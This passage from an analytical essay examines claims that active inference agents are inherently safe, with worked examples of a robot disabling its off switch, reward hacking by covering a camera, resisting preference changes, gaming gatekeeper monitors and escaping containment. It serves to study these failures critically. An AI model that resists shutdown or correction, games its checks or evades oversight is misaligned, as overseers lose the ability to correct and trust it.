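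In the battery simulation, the experimenters could vary the planning horizon. An empowerment maximizer that uses one unit of energy per step can spend only five units in five steps, so a sixth unit doesn't increase its five-step empowerment unless the amount stored counts as an outcome. If it doesn't count, doubling the horizon should roughly double the number of units the agent stores. The active inference agent's stock should instead increase with the risk of a shortage and stay near zero if food is always available.

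In the off-switch simulation, the experimenters would need to vary how averse the active inference agent is to being off, as Mylonas and Moreno-Bote varied the penalty for death. They could then see how strong this aversion must be before the agent disables the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) suggests a variant in which the agent knows it may be wrong about its own utility, which can give it a reason to let a person turn it off.

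Testing a single preference prior would show only how one agent behaves. Testing the general claim would require repeating each trial with many priors, including some that designers wrote for a purpose and some that agents learned from experience. The experimenters could also calculate the potential empowerment of every state each agent visits, as Wilson and colleagues did in their T-maze, but from the true dynamics of the world instead of each agent's beliefs. They could then compare all the agents on one scale and see how often an agent gains empowerment without trying to.

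## The claim that active inference agents are safer by construction

Several supporters of active inference argue, before any such experiment has been done, that active inference agents would be safer than agents trained to maximize reward. Da Costa and colleagues call active inference "a recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making". They argue that users can write an agent's goals into its model and explain whatever it does as a mixture of exploring and pursuing those goals. They add that the risk term makes the agent avoid outcomes it disfavours, which matters in uses such as robot-assisted surgery.

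The software company VERSES made broader promises about its own technology. Its *R&D Overview* lists "intrinsic safety" among the benefits of active inference, describes agents whose decisions are "auditable by design", and contrasts a "homeostatic objective" with reward maximization. VERSES also expects agents that model each other to "identify with entities around them" and so interact more safely.

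Wen (2025), at IBM, gives a different argument for safety in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*. Wen argues that an agent that minimizes surprise will be cautious in unfamiliar situations and responsive to correction. It should also be less prone to *reward hacking*, which means scoring well without doing what the designer wanted.

Some of these statements are about the mathematics of expected free energy, so they should hold for every agent that uses it. Others are about particular software, and only tests of that software can support them.

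### A framework that fits almost any agent

Da Costa and colleagues also argue that active inference is universal, meaning that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves exactly like an active inference agent with some implicit model and preferences. This is useful for comparing theories of agency, but it undercuts the idea that the mathematics of active inference alone makes agents safe. If a reward-maximizing robot that meets the assumptions disables its off switch, some active inference agent would do the same.

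If almost any behaviour fits some model and some set of preferences, finding a fit afterwards tells us little. An explanation is informative when the designer specified the model and preferences beforehand and the agent actually uses them to choose its actions.

Other writers use active inference to describe systems that were not built on it. Kulveit, in *Bridging Predictive Minds*, concludes that large language models fit the framework except that they lack a tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the results. Kulveit expected that closing the loop might bring greater self-awareness and a drive to minimize prediction error. Language models now often act as agents and observe the results, so the description may fit them better than it did. Still, nobody wrote a preference prior for them. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses active inference to describe qualities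 that might make an AI system wise, but does not claim that a system must run on active inference to have them.

Any extra safety must therefore come from how people build the agent, and above all from whether they can read and set its goals.

### Goals that people can read

Wilson and colleagues make the fullest case for explainability. They argue that an observer can reconstruct why an active inference agent acted as it did by inspecting its beliefs, its preferences and the score of each policy (a sequence of actions). By contrast, they say, neural networks that turn inputs directly into actions don't expose their uncertainty or the alternatives they evaluated.

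This is a real advantage for a small agent. Anyone can read that a robot gives 90% to a green lamp, and can calculate which dock it will choose before turning it on. If the robot does something odd, they can check the scores to see whether the cause was a false belief or an unexpected preference. Wilson and colleagues argue that the decision mechanism is never at fault, because the agent always optimizes expected free energy given its model. Under that guarantee, every failure must come from the model or the preferences, and most worries about unsafe agents are already about those two things.

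A preference that people can read can also have consequences they don't foresee. De Vries imagines a designer who specifies only the results a cleaning robot should achieve and leaves it to learn the rest. Suppose this robot's preference assigns a 99% probability to its camera showing a clean floor and 1% to a dirty one. If the robot cleans, the camera will show a clean floor 90% of the time, for a risk of 0.144 nats. If it tapes a photograph of a clean floor over the lens, the camera will always show a clean floor, and the risk falls to 0.010 nats. The robot therefore chooses the photograph, which is reward hacking even though the robot has no reward function.

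Defenders can answer this by placing the preference on the hidden state of the floor. Taping over the lens leaves the floor dirty, so the risk of taping rises to 4.605, while cleaning still scores 0.144. This works as long as the variable the designer labelled "clean floor" tracks whether the floor is actually clean, even in odd cases such as a covered lens.

### When the agent learns its model

That condition is hard to check when the agent has learned its states from data. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) reports that most practical active inference agents rely on learned world models, and often on explicit planning as well. Explicit planning preserves part of what Wilson and colleagues describe, because an inspector can still see which plan scored best and by how much. But the scores refer to states that a network has learned, and an inspector can't fully interpret an entry such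 as "99% for state 17" without knowing what state 17 represents. Finding that out is the same problem researchers face with any other neural network. Wilson and colleagues accept a version of this condition when they write that explainability improves if each state variable stands for a meaningful feature of the environment.

Wen argues more bluntly that in complex environments, the numerical matrices of standard active inference are hard to interpret, and preferences stored in them are no more transparent than the weights of a neural network. Wen would replace the matrices with ordinary English sentences, in which a language model would state its hypotheses, preferences and predictions, and compare plans by their risk, ambiguity and information gain. Agents would form a hierarchy in which preferences are passed down from human values at the top, and the designer could write unchangeable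 safety rules into the prompts.

Sentences are easier to read than matrices, but a neural network still has to interpret them. Wen acknowledges that a model may learn to produce safe-sounding statements that have little connection with its behaviour. The system can also write its own preferences, because a high-level agent creates new agents with different preferences and beliefs when prediction errors persist. Reviewers would have to keep reading the new preferences and beliefs for as long as the system ran.

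Wen proposes such a system as inherently safer, but expects it to show instrumental convergence, including some of the behaviour that worries people about other agents. Its agents might form coalitions, use their reputations to bargain for resources, and protect themselves by updating their beliefs cautiously. Wen asks researchers to watch for survival strategies in obsolete agents that face replacement. As safeguards, Wen proposes requiring agents to state their instrumental goals as extensions of their core preferences, and letting people audit the record of how well each agent predicted. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence that these safeguards would work.

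The largest systems built on active inference don't settle whether people can still understand the model at scale. VERSES's listed results include AXIOM, an agent that learns to play games within minutes, and a robot that carries out long rearrangement tasks. AXIOM represents its world as a set of objects and adds to the model as a game becomes more complex. An inspector would probably find a model made of objects easier to follow than one large network, so AXIOM is some evidence that an agent can learn and remain understandable. VERSES (2025), whose chief scientist was Karl Friston, said in its June newsletter that AXIOM learns and adapts more naturally and efficiently than conventional systems. These are claims about performance. Testing the safety claim would require giving inspectors a learned model and asking them to predict harmful plans before the agent carried them out.

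De Vries, who defends active inference as a basis for robots, writes that the engineering case "remains largely unvalidated". Researchers have demonstrated most of the claimed advantages in small experiments, but not in large physical systems working in real time. VERSES is unlikely to provide those demonstrations, since it announced in June that it was discontinuing its AI operations (VERSES, 2026). That decision isn't evidence against the mathematics, but it leaves the company's promises about its products untested at large scale.

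### How cautious the risk term is

A designer who knows what could go wrong can give the worst outcomes tiny probabilities in the preference prior, to use the risk aversion that Da Costa and colleagues describe.

The risk term is nonetheless *less* cautious than expected utility with the same preferences, because it gives credit for unpredictable results. Suppose a surgical robot's prior gives 90% to full recovery, 9.9% to a minor complication and 0.1% to the patient's death. One procedure always causes the minor complication. Another brings full recovery 65% of the time and death 35% of the time, depending on a hidden condition that becomes clear only afterwards. In nats:

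| Procedure | Expected cost | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Certain minor complication | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| 65% full recovery, 35% death | 2.49 | 1.84 |

A planner that minimizes expected cost accepts the complication. The agent that minimizes risk instead chooses the second procedure, which could kill the patient, because the uncertainty of the outcome lowers that procedure's risk score by 0.65 nats.

The designer could fix this case by making death less probable under the prior, but the required probability is far lower than most people would guess. For the robot to choose the minor complication over a 1% chance of death with full recovery otherwise, the prior on death must be below about one in 10⁹⁸. Even a probability of one in a million gives death a penalty of only 13.8 nats, about six times the penalty for the minor complication. Setting the probability to zero doesn't help either, because every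 plan with any chance of death then has an infinite score, and if all plans carry some chance, the robot cannot rank them.

An agent can only avoid outcomes that its model includes. If the surgical robot has no variable for the nurse beside the table, injuring the nurse adds nothing to its risk. The aversion also applies to losing whatever the prior favours, whether or not people favour it, so an agent that prefers to keep running will be cautious about being switched off.

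### An off switch

An agent can satisfy the homeostatic objective that VERSES describes, for example by keeping a battery within a viable range, so it has less reason to keep accumulating resources. But even a modest goal can give an agent a strong reason to resist interference. The figures below come from the formula for risk, not from an experiment.

Suppose a robot's preference prior gives 99% to being on and 1% to being off. It expects people to switch it off with a probability of 0.3, for reasons it cannot see yet but will observe clearly. It can leave the switch alone or disable it. If it leaves the switch alone, the risk is

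$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.99}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.01}=0.778 \text{ nats}.$$

If the robot disables the switch, the robot will certainly be on, and the risk is $-\ln 0.99$, or 0.010. The robot disables the switch 68% of the time at a precision of 1 and 96% of the time at a precision of 4.

Being off is the surprising outcome for this robot, so minimizing surprise leads it to resist correction, contrary to Wen's argument. Its prior doesn't need to mention the switch for this to happen. A robot that assigns 99% to seeing a green lamp and 1% to seeing nothing gets the same two scores if it sees nothing while it is off, yet someone inspecting its prior would find only a preference for green light.

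However, someone who calculated both scores before turning the robot on would discover the problem. Explicit preferences make this kind of check possible, provided the inspector thinks of the switch and the robot's model includes it.

The designer might then set the prior to match how often people use the switch:

| Preference prior | Chance that people switch it off | Risk if it leaves the switch alone | Risk if it disables the switch |
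|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on, 1% off | 30% | 0.778 | 0.010 |
| 70% on, 30% off | 30% | 0 | 0.357 |
| 70% on, 30% off | 5% | 0.201 | 0.357 |

With the matching prior, leaving the switch alone is the better policy for an active inference agent, whereas an expected-utility agent with the same preferences would disable it. In this case, satiation has the effect that supporters of active inference hope for.

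The last row of the table shows the weakness of this solution. If people become more satisfied with the robot and switch it off only 5% of the time, its risk rises to 0.201. The robot can bring the risk back to zero by making shutdown more likely, which it could do by occasionally switching itself off or by behaving badly enough that people switch it off more often. Even a robot that gives on and off equal prior probability, and so is indifferent between them in the ordinary sense, would prefer people to switch it off half the time.

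The solution also depends on how the robot models people's decisions. If its model treats their use of the switch as pure noise, with no hidden state behind it, ambiguity cancels the satiation. Leaving the switch alone then scores 0.611, while disabling it still scores 0.357. The robot prefers the lower score, so it disables the switch even with the matching prior. Even in the favourable case, a robot that samples its policy at a precision of 1 disables the switch 41% of the time, because the two scores differ by only 0.357 nats. At a precision of 10, this falls to 3%.

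A better prior would distinguish between a robot that is on because nobody objects and one that is on because it ignored a request. Suppose the designer assigns a probability of 69% to running with no request to stop, 30% to being off after a request, and 1% to running despite a request. If requests come 30% of the time, leaving the switch alone has a risk of 0.010 and disabling it has a risk of 1.030, so the robot leaves it alone. It does the same if requests come only 5% of the time, or if it treats them as noise.

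Even this robot has an incentive to get people to make more requests when they make few, because its prior covers how often they ask as well as how it responds. The designer could remove that incentive by scoring only the robot's response to whatever people decide, but this would depart from standard expected free energy, which compares predictions with one fixed distribution over all outcomes. The robot is safe in this example because its preferences, noise and precision were chosen carefully. The designer of a reward maximizer could also reward it for stopping on request.

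De Vries argues that active inference has an advantage because the agent can learn its preferences, whereas a standard reinforcement learning agent has no principled way to resolve doubts about whether its reward function is right. An agent that doubted its own preferences could treat a person reaching for its off switch as evidence about what people want, much as in *The Off-Switch Game*. It would need a model in which people's actions carry information about the right preferences. Learning preferences by counting its own observations would not be enough, because the agent on the frozen lake learned to prefer the hole that way.

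### A gatekeeper for other agents

Free energy could also contribute to safety as a measure for judging the plans of agents that don't use it. Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, built a *gatekeeper*, a program that predicts where an agent's behaviour will lead, compares the predicted outcomes with people's preferences, and intervenes if the risk is too high. Only the gatekeeper has access to the preference prior, so that the agent has less opportunity to game it.

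The idea was tested on a simulated highway with 24 vehicles. Half were aggressive background traffic. The other 12 started with a "Hotshot" driving style, which tolerates tailgating and risky lane changes, and a gatekeeper could switch a vehicle to a "Defensive" style and back. Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, each ten steps long, and scored them for speed, distance from other cars and collisions. It then averaged its risk estimate with those of nearby gatekeepers, so a car might slow down because of the risk to its neighbours.

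Walters and colleagues ran each set-up 1,200 times for up to 80 steps. Putting gatekeepers in four of the 12 vehicles led to slightly but measurably fewer crashes than when all 12 drove in the Hotshot style. With gatekeepers in all 12, the cars travelled about as fast as the Hotshots for the first half of the run, and crashes stayed close to the all-Defensive level before rising above it in the second half. Around step 25, their combined score for speed and safety was clearly better than that of either fixed style.

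The study is good evidence that looking ahead and overriding a driver can reduce crashes, but weak evidence for anything specific to active inference. The gatekeepers could fully observe the simulated traffic, so Walters and colleagues dropped the entropy terms from their risk measure. They note that the remaining measure is identical to discounted expected utility. Any planner with the same penalties would therefore have made the same decisions.

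The experiment also didn't test whether hiding the preferences prevents gaming. The vehicles followed fixed driving rules and learned nothing, so they couldn't have exploited the gatekeeper even if they had known its preferences. A driver that learns might discover, without seeing the prior, which manoeuvres the gatekeeper allows. Walters and colleagues expect the full measure, with its entropy terms, to be useful when gatekeepers have only a partial view, and an experiment under those conditions would be more informative.

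### Curiosity about other people

The gatekeepers took account of other cars because Walters and colleagues averaged the risk estimates. VERSES expects active inference itself to produce something similar. Its research roadmap starts with curious agents, followed by agents that reason about what they will come to believe, and then "sympathetic" agents that can take the perspective of the people they deal with. The final stage is a network of such agents and people.

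Understanding people would prevent some harm. If a care robot can tell that a patient is in pain, it won't misread a grimace and keep lifting the patient's arm. Misunderstandings like this may cause many accidents, and an agent driven to reduce its uncertainty has reason to clear them up.

But perspective-taking only gives an agent knowledge of other people, and how the agent uses it depends on its preferences. A con artist, for example, uses such knowledge to deceive. In the off-switch example, a robot that doesn't know whether someone means to switch it off can gain 0.611 nats of information by finding out. It gains the same amount whether it asks, reads the person's messages or stages a small fault to see how they react. Expected free energy favours asking only if the preference prior penalizes the other methods or if asking is more reliable. Knowing the person's intention also puts the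 robot in a better position to change that intention.

Walters and colleagues are wary of curiosity for a related reason. They suggest that a risk measure that discourages exploration may be better for safety-critical applications, where people want to minimize unexpected behaviour, and they reserve expected free energy for fields such as research and corporate strategy. So two groups that start from free energy disagree about whether the information term makes an agent safer. They may both be right about different settings, since the dangers of curiosity are different for a laboratory assistant than for a driver.

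### From outside constraints to preferences

Wilson and colleagues draw a conclusion about governance from their T-maze. They argue that the controls that work on an agent depend on how much empowerment it has:

| Empowerment | Controls that Wilson and colleagues expect to work |
|---|---|
| Zero | Physical constraints only |
| Intermediate | Direct outside controls and shaping of preferences |
| Maximal | Social, normative or preference-shaping input that engages the agent's own model |

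They conclude that as empowerment rises, governance must move from external control to "internal modulation". They warn that current AI governance strategies will fall short once agents can set their own priorities and act without direct human control.

The T-maze contains no overseer and tests no controls, so the table is an interpretation, not a result. The scale is also an odd guide to policy, because an agent's place on it can change with every move. The same agent starts in the middle row, moves to the bottom row when it reads an arrow, and moves to the top row when it walks into a trap. Part of the conclusion is nearly true by definition, since locking an agent in a room reduces its actual influence over the world. Highly empowered agents are those that no effective constraint currently holds, but this doesn't show that a constraint would fail if someone imposed it.

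The idea behind the table is still sensible. An agent that understands its surroundings well can find more ways to escape containment, so people who rely on containment alone will need to improve it as agents improve. They are safer if they can also make sure that the agent has no preference for escaping. Active inference helps with this to the extent that it lets designers specify preferences explicitly and calculate what will follow from them. In this respect, the conclusion of Wilson and colleagues supports the safety claim.

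The claim that active inference agents are safe *by construction* is weaker if control of a capable agent depends on its preferences, because the architecture alone then cannot make it safe. An error in the prior also becomes more serious as the agent gains influence, and engineers must still be able to change its preferences after it becomes capable. Suppose they plan to reverse the preferences of a robot whose prior gives 90% to green and 10% to red, and the robot foresees that it will then steer towards red. Under its current prior, each step of seeing red has a surprisal of 2.303 nats, compared with 0.105 for green, so it has reason to prevent the change. If its model has no variable for the engineers' plan, it will not resist, but that protection disappears once it learns enough about its own workings to add one.

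A preference prior that is easy to correct is also easy to misuse, which is a practical consequence of retargetability. Wen notes that malicious actors could manipulate the preferences in a transparent system or exploit its exposed model of the world, and proposes access controls and encryption. These are external constraints, as are the open standards for AI governance that VERSES describes developing with the IEEE, an engineering standards body. Someone has to decide who may edit the prior and prevent both intruders and the agent itself from editing it, so shaping a powerful agent's preferences still depends on some of the external control that Wilson and colleagues expect to become less effective.
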